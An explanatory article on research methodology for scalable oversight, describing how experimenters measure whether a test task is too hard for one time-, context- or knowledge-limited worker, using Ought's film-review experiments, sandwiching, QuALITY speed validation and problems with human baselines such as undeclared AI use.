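# How researchers verify that a test task is too hard for a single bounded worker

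## What it means for a task to be too hard for one worker

Factored cognition is the idea that a group can solve a large intellectual task by splitting it into small, self-contained pieces and giving each piece to a separate worker who doesn't see the whole task. Ought (2018), a non-profit that did much of the early experimental work, described its project as a test of whether people can answer difficult questions this way.

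A bounded worker is a person or model that works under a stated limit of time, context or knowledge. Bounded workers can answer a question about a long novel by decomposition, which means splitting the question into subquestions for different workers. Suppose the question is why one character did not kiss another. The first worker sees only the question and writes subquestions, such as which chapters bring the two characters together. Other workers each read one chapter and answer one subquestion. The first worker then composes an answer from their answers, although no one has read the whole book.

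Interest in decomposition comes largely from research on scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines this as the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the relevant skills. If many limited people can together judge work that none of them could judge alone, their verdict can be used to train or check a model stronger than any of them. In iterated amplification, one such scheme, a model learns to imitate the group's answers, and copies of that model then replace the workers, so each round starts with more capable workers. These uses all assume that decomposition adds something, and the experiments test that assumption.

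However, a system can score well even when decomposition contributes nothing. If the first worker in the example had already read the novel, she could ignore every report and write down the right answer, and the experimenters would learn nothing about decomposition. The same is true of any task that one worker can do alone. A question that nobody can answer is also a poor test, because every method fails on it.

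### The claim in four numbers

Four accuracies make the requirement exact:

- W is the unassisted baseline, the accuracy that one bounded worker reaches alone.
- R is the reference performance, the accuracy of people who work without the limit, such as untimed readers or experts.
- D is the accuracy of the decomposed system.
- c is chance, the accuracy of blind guessing: 50% on true-or-false questions, 25% with four options, close to zero when people write their own answers.

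A task qualifies as a test of decomposition if W is well below R and R is well above c. The difference R − W is the headroom, the room a method has to show a gain. The condition on c is usually redundant because W seldom falls below chance, but it matters when tempting wrong options push W that low. Suppose that W is 10% and R is 27% on four-option questions. The headroom is 17 points, but the reference readers score only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing.

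How large a gap counts as "well below" depends on the number of questions. With 100 questions and accuracies near 50%, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so a 10-point gap between two separate samples could easily be noise.

Once a task qualifies, D is informative, and (D − W)/(R − W) gives the share of the gap between W and R that decomposition closed. A D close to R shows that at least one way of splitting the task works, but one close to W is weaker evidence, because it counts only against the split, instructions and workers tested, and a better split may exist.

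An experiment by Ought (2020) provides all four numbers. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge then saw only one step of this argument and rated how likely it was to hold. The system accepted a claim only if every step passed.

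Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance, which was about 50%. Their median credence was 50% for both true and false claims, and a forced guess was right for 20 of 51 claims. With cut-offs that Ought tuned after the fact, accuracy was only 55% with the claim alone and 69% with the fuller arguments. R was 100% by construction, because the experts who had read the whole review defined what was true. Decomposition therefore closed about 31% of the headroom between 55% and 100%.

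That value of R is somewhat doubtful. Ought reviewed 21 claims that the system had got wrong under one setting and attributed eight of the errors partly to claims whose truth was unclear, so a second careful reader would probably have scored below 100%.

### Too hard for whom, under which limit, by which score

The film reviews also show how much a task's being "too hard" depends on the set-up. A review might run to 5,000 characters, which any of the judges could have read in a few minutes. The task was beyond one worker only because Ought withheld the text. Withholding it is legitimate, since the short review stands in for collections of books that no judge could read, but the claim that one worker fails applies only under that limit.

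The scoring rule also affects the measured accuracy. Ought had to choose which percentile of the judges' ratings to use for each step and how high it had to be for the step to pass. Applied to the same ratings, three settings gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%, and the lowest is no better than the tuned score for bare claims.

Whether a task is too hard also depends on which worker is tested. In one group of five people whom Bowman and colleagues tested without assistance, one participant answered 84% of a set of exam questions correctly, while the other four averaged 57%. In another group, which answered questions about stories under a time limit, one participant scored 89% and the others averaged 49%. The typical worker failed at these tasks, but one in each group succeeded.

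The difference matters more for a decomposed system than for one person, because the system uses many workers. If one person in five can do the task alone, a random draw of ten people includes at least one such person 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Whether that person can solve the task for the group depends on how much of it each worker sees. A low average W is enough to support the claim that a method helps typical people, but the stronger claim that the group did what none of its members could also needs evidence about the best worker.

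### Time, context and knowledge

A reader with five minutes for a story of about 5,000 words faces a time limit, because the story ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The film-review judges faced a context limit, because they had time to spare but lacked the text. A worker who has the time and the whole input but lacks the training faces a knowledge limit, as when a cardiologist gets a case that depends on neurology. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) studies tasks that no single specialist can solve, and uses the fact that a specialist can often still tell which options are wrong.

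How experimenters obtain R depends on the type of limit. They can remove a time limit by giving the same person another half hour, and a context limit by showing that person the rest of the text. They can't remove a knowledge limit as quickly, so they have to bring in other people. Those people may also differ from the first group in motivation or test-taking practice, so the gap between W and R may reflect more than knowledge.

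A worker can also have several limits at once. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who direct an AI model to build software, and describes them as short of both expertise and the time and effort needed to spell out what they want. When such a person fails, we can't tell from the failure alone which shortage caused it.

### Long, hard for models, hard to check

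The length of a task doesn't reliably show whether it is too hard for one worker. A question about a 400-page report is easy if the executive summary contains the answer, while a reader with a whole day to work may be unable to answer a two-line question in quantum chemistry.

Difficulty for current AI models is a poor guide too. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave questions from nine test sets to people recruited online and to GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. On FACTS Search, a set of factual questions, individual people scored 58.5% and the model scored 86.7%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, people scored 9.5% and the model scored 19.3%. The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the items. A test set may therefore be hard for people and fairly easy for a model,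 so W has to come from the kind of worker who will take part in the experiment. If the bounded workers are models, that means the same model under the same limit.

Being hard to check is another separate property. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on the correct answer, from fuzzy ones, where success is hard to specify. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues call fuzzy tasks hard to supervise when human judgement of them is systematically flawed.

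Oversight researchers care most about tasks that are hard to supervise, but those make bad test tasks because both R and D require a ground truth. This is an answer that the experimenters have good reason to treat as correct. It can come from an expert who has seen everything, as with the film reviews, or from an existing answer key. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitutes for the hard-to-supervise tasks: tasks that are easy for an expert to supervise but hard for a non-expert, and research problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training cutoff. Every test of decomposition therefore uses questions that somebody can already answer, so any conclusion about questions that nobody can answer is an extrapolation.

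### What Ought wanted from a test task

Ought's *A set of tasks for evaluating scalable problem solving* sets out the properties that such tasks should have. Four of them bear on the numbers above:

- The task calls for more outside knowledge than one person can handle. Ought's example is answering questions about books.
- It involves concepts that no individual can learn in the available time. Here Ought proposes early exercises from a mathematics textbook, such as a proof that a formal language has no grammatical formula of length six. A student gets there by way of the preceding pages, which a worker with a few minutes has no time to study.
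- It is no more complex than necessary. If two tasks test the same properties, Ought prefers the one that needs fewer calls on human workers.
- The quality of the solutions changes in interesting ways as the budget grows.

The requirements on knowledge and concepts are meant to keep W low. The budget requirement concerns D. If D stays flat across every budget the experimenters can test, they cannot tell whether the method will never work or needs ten times as many workers. The simplicity requirement works against the others, because a single worker can do a task that has been simplified enough.

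Ought wanted the tasks to exercise other abilities, including explicit step-by-step reasoning where people would normally rely on intuition, and reasoning about which strategy to use. It thought a system that succeeded at all of the tasks could probably handle much more complex ones with a large enough budget. But it did not expect to become confident that such a system could do everything, because new kinds of failure might appear only at very large budgets.

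The list is a sensible guide to choosing tasks, but it does not require researchers to measure W or R. Two of Ought's five proposed tasks, choosing a holiday rental and deciding what to work on next, also have no obvious ground truth beyond the satisfaction of the person who asked, so R would be hard to determine for either.

### Sandwiching

Sandwiching, a design Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, builds W and R into the choice of participants. As Bowman and colleagues describe it, researchers pick a task on which a model is already more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. The non-experts use the oversight technique being tested to try to get reliable performance out of the model, without any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. The experts take part only at the end, when they evaluate how well the non-experts did. If M is the model's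 ability, the design requires W < M < R.

Decomposition is one technique that non-experts can use. Zhou and colleagues had a model break the specification of a website into a tree of small decisions, which users settled mostly by selecting or ranking options. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the document, it met 55% of the intended requirements, compared with 36% after an ordinary free-form chat. They also compared the method with coding tools that wrote the document without any interaction. Neither comparison measures W, the score a non-expert would get by writing the document alone. In the main experiment, another language model played the non-experts. The gain over chat may well be real, but Zhou and colleagues assumed, rather than tested, that the user could not do the job unaided.

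A technique has to beat M, the middle layer of the sandwich, as well as W, and there may be little room above M when M approaches R. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which extra assistance gave human judges no overall advantage over simply consulting a highly accurate model.

### Whether the pieces are easier than the whole

Headroom makes it possible for decomposition to help, but does not guarantee that any split of the task will. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current oversight protocols assume a single person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, but in hard research experts will still disagree about some subtasks. They argue that decomposition is still useful as long as each subtask is easier to judge correctly than the main task. They regard how far this holds for alignment research as an open question.

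Xu and colleagues have some evidence from easier material. They took 191 items on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence, had the model split each one into subtasks, and asked people to answer the subtasks on which the model was least sure. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long stories and by 10 on FACTS Search, but did not rise on three test sets about detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the subtasks split up the content of a conversation without addressing whether the speaker was deceiving anyone. The samples are small, and people saw the model's proposed answers, so decomposition may not account for all of the gains.

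Splitting a task into easier pieces may also not be enough. In Ought's experiment, the fuller arguments had about four steps each, and a true claim was accepted only if every step passed. If judges get each step right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, they get all four right 52% of the time (0.85⁴), which is about the initial accuracy of judges who saw only the claim.

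## Measuring what one worker achieves unassisted

To measure W, the score one worker achieves unassisted, researchers give the test questions to workers like those in the decomposed system, under the same limit but without the method. This score can be too low or too high. Bored or confused participants score below their ability, which makes the task look harder than it is and can make a useless method appear to help. Participants who secretly consult a chatbot may score above their ability, which makes a good test task look too easy.

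Readers can judge such a score only if they know how the experimenters obtained it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what AI developers should publish about their tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. If they compare a model with people, developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should also report the time allowed, the tools available, what motivated people to do well, the uncertainty in the scores, and any difference between the human and model versions of the test. The standard covers only reporting, so a badly run baseline can still satisfy it. The paper refers readers to K. L. Wei and colleagues (2025) for advice on running a baseline. McCaslin and colleagues are concerned that an artificially low human score makes a model look more dangerous than it is. In a decomposition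 experiment, the same error makes the method look more useful than it is.

### One baseline, step by step

Bowman and colleagues reported most of these details for their sandwiching experiment. They used two sets of four-option questions, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, and many of the questions need specialist knowledge. The QuALITY questions are about stories of around 5,000 words.

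Bowman and colleagues drew 100 random questions for the unassisted condition and another 100 for the assisted condition, in which people could chat with a language model. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited, trained and paid ten people, five for each set. Each participant answered every question in their set.

In the unassisted condition, people saw the same screen without the model and were not allowed to use outside resources, including web search. They picked an answer and marked their confidence on a five-point scale from 25% to certain. MMLU had no time limit. On QuALITY, a five-minute timer started when the task opened, and the software submitted the selected answer when time ran out. Five minutes is much longer than the 45 seconds QuALITY's makers allowed when checking that a quick keyword search isn't enough to find the answer.

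Everyone finished the assisted questions before starting the unassisted ones, and the screen showed the correct answer after each question. Bowman and colleagues point out that anything people learnt from this would raise W and so make a gain from assistance harder to find. They saw little sign of learning, with accuracy improving by an average of 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

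However, other effects of the order could lower W. People answered 100 other questions before the unassisted ones, so they may have been tired. On QuALITY they had also practised the wrong skill, because the instructions told them not to read the story from start to finish and to ask the assistant for help. The usual remedy is to have half the participants begin unassisted and measure the effect of order, although five people are too few to measure it well.

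### The scores

| Accuracy reported by Bowman and colleagues | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone (W) | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simplest prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompt | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Published expert estimate (R) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The headroom is about 33 points on MMLU and 45 on QuALITY. People using the model scored about 10 points above the model's best score on its own.

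The QuALITY expert figure is more reliable than the MMLU one because it was measured, using a team of readers who had no time limit. The MMLU paper only hypothesised that a committee of experts would reach 90%, and Bowman and colleagues knew of no other human scores on the test. If such a committee would score 80%, the headroom on MMLU is 23 points instead of 33, and people working with the model were already scoring close to 80%.

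Both expert figures also measure groups, while W measures one person. When the unassisted participants pooled their MMLU answers in a vote weighted by confidence, they scored 66%. About nine of the 33 points may therefore come from comparing a group with an individual, rather than from expertise.

### The two people who could do the task

Bowman and colleagues left their two high scorers (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) out of the table's human averages, so each average covers only four participants. Both had beaten the model's best score, so they did not fit the sandwiching design. The researchers could not completely rule out cheating, but their other dealings with the pair suggested that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

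Removing them makes sense if the aim is to test whether a model helps people who need help. But Bowman and colleagues chose whom to remove based on unassisted scores, which W is supposed to measure, so W is low partly because of this rule. Putting the two back raises W to 62.6% on MMLU ((84 + 4 × 57.2)/5) and 56.7% on QuALITY, which reduces the headroom to 27 and 37 points, respectively.

That still leaves a lot of room for a method to help typical people, but dropping the high scorers doesn't show that no single person can do the task. On QuALITY, one of the five scored within five points of the untimed readers.

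Bowman and colleagues concede that the exclusion creates a selection effect, which they call "real but unavoidable". The effect makes it harder to observe cases where the model fails to help. Someone who scores 89% alone has little to gain from a model that scores 67%, and might do worse by trusting it.

The experiment is also too small to show how common such people are. Finding one in a sample of five gives an exact 95% confidence interval for the true share of under 1% to about 72%.

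A cleaner design would screen people in advance. The experimenters would set a cut-off, test candidates on separate questions, admit only those who score below it, and then measure W on new questions. The result would explicitly apply to people below the cut-off, and the experimenters would not exclude anyone for scoring high on the test itself.

### How far off the averages could be

If a worker answers n questions and gets a proportion p right, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 100 questions and a score near 50%, that is about 5 percentage points, so the 95% interval around one person's score of 57% runs from about 47% to 67%.

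Four people answering 100 questions each produce 400 answers. If these were 400 independent trials, the standard error would be 2.5 points. They aren't independent, because all four people tend to miss the same obscure questions, and a sample that happens to contain many of those pulls all four scores down together. Let ρ be the correlation between two people's results on the same question. The standard error of the average of m people is then

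√( p(1 − p) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / (mn) ).

With four people and an illustrative ρ of 0.3, the standard error is 3.4 points, the same as for about 210 independent answers. If ρ were 1, the other three people would add no information beyond the first person's answers, and the standard error would be 5 points again.

This calculation accounts for chance in which questions were sampled, but not in which people were. On QuALITY, one person scored 89% and the other four averaged 48.6%. The standard deviation between people is therefore at least 18 points, which gives the average of all five a standard error of at least 8 points as an estimate for people in general. Testing more people would reduce that error, while adding questions would hardly help. McCaslin and colleagues recommend choosing the number of participants with a power calculation, which estimates in advance how many are needed to detect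 a difference of a given size.

The gains from using the model are large relative to the uncertainty from the choice of questions. If each average has the full error of a single 100-question score, the 18-point gain on MMLU is nearly three times its standard error, and the 28-point gain on QuALITY is more than four times. Part of each gain could still come from easier questions in the assisted condition, but the standard error already accounts for that possibility. Using the same questions twice would have removed this source of noise, but participants would have known the answers the second time.

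### Pay and effort

Surge paid participants at least $20 an hour for active work, with no bonus for correct answers. Bowman and colleagues believe that everyone made a serious effort, and participants sent them several pages of comments each. This suggests good effort overall, but participants may have tried less hard on the unassisted questions. Their average confidence on these questions was only 38% for QuALITY, and someone who expects to be nearly guessing has little reason to keep scanning a story until the timer runs out. A bonus for correct answers would have shown whether effort was the problem. If W had stayed the same with the bonus, low effort would be an unlikely explanation for a low score.

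In the sample report that McCaslin and colleagues wrote as a model for developers, fictional experts earn $200 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $200 for a high score. Real baselines are usually cheaper. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, compared the models with 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers. Each received $70 for a session of up to five hours if their answers passed quality checks. Those checks discourage random clicking but don't reward a participant for spending ten more minutes on a hard question.

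Unclear questions also waste effort. As far as Bowman and colleagues knew, nobody had tested people on MMLU questions before, and they found recurring formatting errors in their pilot runs. MMLU's maintainers fixed the most systematic ones before the experiment. Without the pilots, W might have been lower for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

### Keeping help out

Bowman and colleagues ran their experiment before ChatGPT was released. Experimenters who recruit online today can't assume that people who agree to work alone will do so.

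Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They suspected 8% of Prolific participants and 83.7% of Mechanical Turk participants of using AI. They flagged anyone who both copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted at least once per open-ended question, or who admitted to using AI. Nobody on Prolific admitted to it. Xu and Malkin could not confirm their suspicions, so both rates are estimates.

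The rates may also not carry over to a test like MMLU. The survey asked for opinions, partly in writing, whereas a multiple-choice test only requires a click. Someone who photographs the question with a phone and then clicks an answer pastes nothing, so experimenters would find undeclared help harder to detect on these tests, which researchers often use for baselines.

Undeclared AI use doesn't necessarily raise scores. The survey included a reading-comprehension question that current chatbots answer correctly, but only 67.4% of the suspected AI users got it right, compared with 90.9% of the others. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people had a chatbot write the long answers and then clicked through the multiple-choice questions carelessly. In a baseline, such people would lower W.

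Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from online workers, 44 had observed AI-generated ones. The other 56 may have received none or may not have looked closely. More experienced researchers reported AI-generated answers more often.

The usual precautions against participants using AI are weak. Most of the researchers who took precautions relied on warnings, which Velutharambath and colleagues think may give some participants the idea of using AI. Xu and Malkin flagged none of 50 Prolific participants for suspected AI use after asking them not to use it, compared with four of 50 without the request, but a difference that small could be chance. Of the 44 researchers who had observed AI use, 28 treated unusually fast completion as a sign of it. But Xu and Malkin's suspected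 users were, if anything, slower; their median time was about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else.

Technical barriers work better, but people can get around them. The 2026 study *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* needed a group who wrote stories without AI. It made participants work in full-screen mode, warned them whenever they left it, blocked pasting, and checked whether they paused and revised as human writers do. The paper acknowledges that these measures don't rule out the use of AI on a second device.

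Supervision seems to work better. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares maths problems that students can easily hand to a chatbot with graph-based problems that are harder to hand over. After ChatGPT's release, response times on the first kind fell relative to the second by about 1.1% per quarter in unsupervised tests but didn't change in supervised ones. Response times are only indirect evidence of cheating, but a general change in students' abilities or motivation should have appeared in both settings.

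Banning chatbots while allowing web search has become difficult too, since search engines now often display an AI-written answer above the links. *AwarenessBench* counts search engines among its forbidden AI tools, which keeps AI answers out but also makes the workers more limited than people with ordinary internet access. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) let the 76 people in their comparison group use the internet, but only on laptops the study provided, with language models blocked on both the device and the network. The group also had no email or messaging, so they couldn't ask anyone for help. Four people still reported occasional AI use, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions. This is probably about as close to unassisted as a long study can get, and it required supervised sessions over eight weeks.

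Some people now won't work without AI. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, paid experienced programmers to do their own tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. More programmers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop people from choosing what to submit, but some would still refuse to take part. The remaining volunteers may be unusually comfortable working alone, in which case W would be too high for workers in general.

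### When the worker is a model

A model's score depends on how the experimenters prompt it. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, the model got 57.2% on MMLU when it had to name an option straight away, and 61.9% when five solved examples came before the question. It reached 65.6% when it also wrote out its reasoning 20 times and a second model, trained on human preferences, picked the best attempt. Using only the first prompt would have understated the model's ability by at least eight points. Some of the improvement came from extra computation rather than better prompting, so a fair comparison has to account for the computation used.

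An early experiment on decomposition with GPT-3, a 2020 language model, shows how much the choice of baseline can affect the result. EleutherAI, an open research group, gave the model nested sums such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6, together with ten solved examples. In one version, the examples showed only the answers, and the model had to answer immediately. In the other, the examples showed every intermediate step, and the model wrote out its own steps. On the simplest sums, accuracy was 15% with direct answers and 66% with steps. With two levels of nesting it was 4% and 39%, and with three levels 2% and 17%.

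Writing out steps also gives a model more computation, because the model does another round of it for every piece of text it produces. EleutherAI therefore added spaces to the direct prompts until they were as long as the stepwise ones. Accuracy on the simplest sums fell slightly, to 14%, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain.

EleutherAI treated the stepwise version as decomposition, but a single run of the model wrote all the steps and had access to the whole problem throughout, like one person with pen and paper. A fair test of whether separate workers add anything should therefore use 66% as W, since the 15% was measured without letting the model write out its steps.

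In a second experiment, EleutherAI did divide the work. It defined a series of functions, each in terms of the one before, and used separate queries to find which values the model needed and to combine them. Accuracy on the simplest problems was 22%, compared with 2.8% for direct answers. However, the model also wrote out intermediate steps in the separate queries where a calculation needed them, which it did not do in the direct answers. The results include no score for a single run that writes out its steps for the whole problem, so we can't tell how much of the 19-point gain came from dividing the work.

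Some of GPT-3's failures may also have had little to do with arithmetic. At three levels of nesting, 46% of the stepwise answers were malformed, often because of unbalanced brackets, and EleutherAI suggests that the examples may not have specified the task well enough. The number of examples may have mattered too. With 100 examples in the prompt, OpenAI had reported a score of 21.3% on a similar, slightly easier task, about six points above EleutherAI's score for direct answers with ten examples.

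Many current models reason in writing before they answer, and users can often set how much they reason. That setting can be part of the limit if the experimenters state it. Suppose the bounded worker is a model that may write at most 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). W is then the best score that careful prompting can get within that cap. If the model scores about 40% with several different prompts, the experimenters can raise the cap to 20,000. A sharp rise in accuracy would mean that the cap was limiting the model's score, and the new score could serve as R. If accuracy stays flat, the model probably lacks something that more reasoning doesn't supply, or the prompts are still poor.

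Experimenters have much more reason to refine the decomposed system's prompts than the baseline's. Tuning both equally, on questions outside the test, removes the advantage this gives the decomposed system. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report the prompts, tools and sampling method, along with any cap on time or tokens, so that outsiders can judge whether a low score reflects the model or the set-up. They also ask how many questions the model refused. If a biology test marks refusals as wrong answers, a model that declines a fifth of the questions can't score above 80%, however easy they are.

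## Time limits and questions that fast readers miss

A time limit is an easy way to make one person fail at a task that has a known answer. Experimenters stop some people early to measure W and let others finish to measure R. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) did this in *QuALITY* for several thousand questions about long texts. In the timed part, which they called speed validation, people answered under a very short limit, and a question counted as hard if most of them missed it.

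### How Pang and colleagues tested their questions

They hired 22 writers, most of whom had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Two writers worked on each text, usually a science-fiction story, which was 1,500 to 6,000 words long. Each writer read the whole text and wrote ten questions with four options each, for a total of 20 questions per text. They asked the writers for questions that had one clear answer and drew on several parts of the text.

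Five annotators then answered each question under a time limit. They first read the question and the options, without the text, for as long as they liked. When they pressed a button, the text appeared for 40 seconds, and they could skim it or search for a word. It then disappeared, and they had five more seconds to choose. A blank counted as a wrong answer.

Another three to five annotators worked without a time limit. They read the text carefully and answered all 20 questions, which took almost an hour. After each question they said whether it had a single best answer, how much of the text a reader would need to answer it, and which wrong option was the most tempting.

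Pang and colleagues used the untimed annotators' responses to decide whether to keep a question. They kept it if more than half of the votes, including the writer's own, went to one answer and most annotators thought the question was answerable and unambiguous. The timed annotators' answers determined only the question's label, which was HARD if most of them got the question wrong and EASY otherwise.

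### Catch questions and bonuses

A wrong answer after 45 seconds is weak evidence that a question is hard if the annotator was clicking at random. Pang and colleagues therefore made one question in ten a catch question, which they wrote to be answerable in 45 seconds. One might ask who spoke a certain line, which an annotator could find by searching for the quotation. Annotators got 83.8% of the catch questions right, so most annotators were clearly trying. The 16% they missed suggests that some of their errors on the real questions were also slips, although nobody had checked the catch questions for mistakes.

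The timed annotators earned $2.25 for ten questions, plus 20 cents for each correct answer. The untimed annotators earned $6.50 per text, plus 50 cents for each question on which they agreed with the majority about both the answer and whether the question was sound. The untimed annotators' bonus may have hidden some bad questions, because most questions were sound and an annotator who was unsure would usually earn more by calling a question sound.

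Writers received $12.50 per text, plus a $1.20 bonus for each question that most timed annotators missed, provided that most untimed annotators agreed with the writer's answer and judged the question sound. Without that condition, writers could have earned the bonus with trick questions that had two defensible answers. On average, 4.2 of a writer's ten questions earned the bonus. Pang and colleagues also tried 12 transcribed conversations but dropped them because many writers found it very difficult to write hard questions about short, everyday talk.

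### What the annotators scored

Pang and colleagues kept 6,737 of the 7,620 questions, and 49.9% of those they kept were HARD. To measure R, they had three new annotators answer each of 367 questions without a time limit and took the majority vote. The vote matched the official answer on 93.5% of the questions, including 89.1% of the HARD ones and 97.0% of the rest. One reader would probably score slightly lower than a vote of three. During the main data collection, individual untimed annotators agreed with the official answers 91.2% of the time, although their own votes had helped set those answers.

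The timed annotators averaged 48.2% on the writers' questions. Their accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they found better ways to search. Writers were getting feedback on how to make their questions harder over the same period, so the annotators' real improvement may have been larger. A question that was HARD in the first round might have been EASY in the last. If researchers measure W with new workers and then test a method on practised ones, up to 19 points of apparent gain could come from practice.

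A question is labeled HARD only if at most two of the five timed annotators answer it correctly, so their accuracy on the HARD questions can't exceed 40%. Because the label depends on those same answers, and luck affects which questions five people miss, an experimenter who wants W for the HARD questions has to test new people on them.

### What a miss in 45 seconds means

Pang and colleagues reasoned correctly that a question doesn't need a broad understanding of the text if someone can find the answer by skimming or searching. But a question that fast readers miss may not need broad understanding either. Suppose a question asks why a pilot distrusts the ship's doctor, and the answer depends on one sentence about a ring. Fast readers could miss the question because a search for "pilot" or "doctor" may never lead them to that sentence.

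The untimed annotators' ratings suggest that such questions are common. They said that a reader needed at least a third of the text in 26.1% of their ratings of HARD questions, compared with 21.7% for EASY ones. In almost 19% of the HARD ratings, they said a sentence or two was enough. However, the annotators agreed only weakly about this. Their median Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.12. Ratings this noisy could hide a real difference between the two sets, but they still give little reason to think that a HARD question usually requires the whole text.

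If one page contains the answer to a HARD question, the workers in a decomposition experiment only have to find that page. Their success would show that many people search faster than one, but it would be weak evidence that people who have each read a part of the text can combine what they know.

Missing a question in 45 seconds is also weak evidence that a reader would miss it in five minutes. In five minutes, a reader can get through between a sixth and a third of a typical QuALITY story and search the rest.

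### Accuracy as a function of time

A single time limit gives one point on a curve of accuracy against time. A simple model of the curve is

a(t) = c + (R − c) × F(t),

where a(t) is accuracy under a limit of t, c is chance, and F(t) is the share of the answerable questions that people have solved by then. The model assumes that they guess blindly on the others. For the timed QuALITY annotators, c is 25%, R is 93.5% and a(45 seconds) is 48.2%, so F is about 34%.

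Two sets of questions could both have an F of 34% at 45 seconds, yet F could rise much faster in one than in the other. Suppose that in the first set F reaches 90% after two minutes, because each answer is on a single page. In the second, F is only 40% after five minutes and takes 20 minutes to reach 90%. If the bounded workers get five minutes, they will score at least 87% on the first set, which leaves no more than 7 points of headroom. On the second set they will score 52%, which leaves 41 points.

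To tell these cases apart, experimenters can test the same kind of worker under several limits, such as 45 seconds, two minutes, five minutes, 15 minutes and no limit. They should assign the limits at random and never show anyone the same question twice. One worker begins to succeed at roughly the limit where accuracy starts to climb. The experimenters can then give bounded workers less time than that, and report the limits at which one worker fails, such as any limit up to five minutes.

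Published scores are a poor basis for such a curve because they come from different groups of people. The people Bowman and colleagues tested on QuALITY had more than six times as long as Pang and colleagues' annotators, and scored at most nine points higher, even with the speed-reader included. But Pang and colleagues' annotators had passed a reading test that 70% of candidates failed, and had practised searching for answers over several rounds. They might have scored much higher if given five minutes.

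In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) compared several time limits while testing whether written arguments for a right and a wrong answer help people who don't have time to read the text. In the main experiment, 194 online workers answered QuALITY questions reduced to two answer options. They had 90 seconds with the text and then up to 30 seconds to choose.

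Before that, 55 pilot judges had worked under limits of 60, 90 or 120 seconds, which made almost no difference to their accuracy. The paper is slightly inconsistent about the direction of the difference. Its body says people were a little less accurate at 120 seconds than at 90, while an appendix describes a small rise in accuracy with longer limits, mainly among people who had only the text.

One explanation is that an extra minute is too little to help with a 5,000-word text. Another is that people didn't use the time. In the main experiment, workers who had only the text took a median of 69 seconds, and those with longer average times were no more accurate.

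Their pay gave them little reason to continue. They earned 15 cents per question and another 40 cents if they were right, which comes to $16.40 an hour for someone who takes 90 seconds per question and gets 65% right. To earn as much at 120 seconds per question, that person would have to get 99% right. A longer time limit may change nothing when workers have their own reasons to stop, so experimenters should record the time people use as well as the time they allow. Hourly pay with a bonus for accuracy would better show how much extra time can help.

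Experimenters can also base a limit on measured reading times. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues ran a pilot with 32 judges and kept the better half. Three-quarters of the time, these judges spent under 101 seconds on the first arguments, and three-quarters of the time they spent under 195 seconds on the text. Together these add up to almost five minutes, which became the limit for each judgement in the main experiment. The limit was meant to give judges enough time for all their reading, whereas Pang and colleagues wanted one too short for reading the text. If a method fails even when judges have enough time, experimenters can be fairly confident that the time limit wasn't the reason.

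### Fifteen minutes, half an hour, two hours

Longer texts and harder searches need longer time limits. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) contains 503 four-option questions about texts such as novels, reports and computer code, which have a median length of 54,000 words. The researchers returned a question to its writer if three language models all answered it correctly, or if a human reviewer with search tools answered it correctly within three minutes. Reviewers answered 53.7% of the questions correctly and, when allowed to answer "I don't know" after 15 minutes, did so for 8%.

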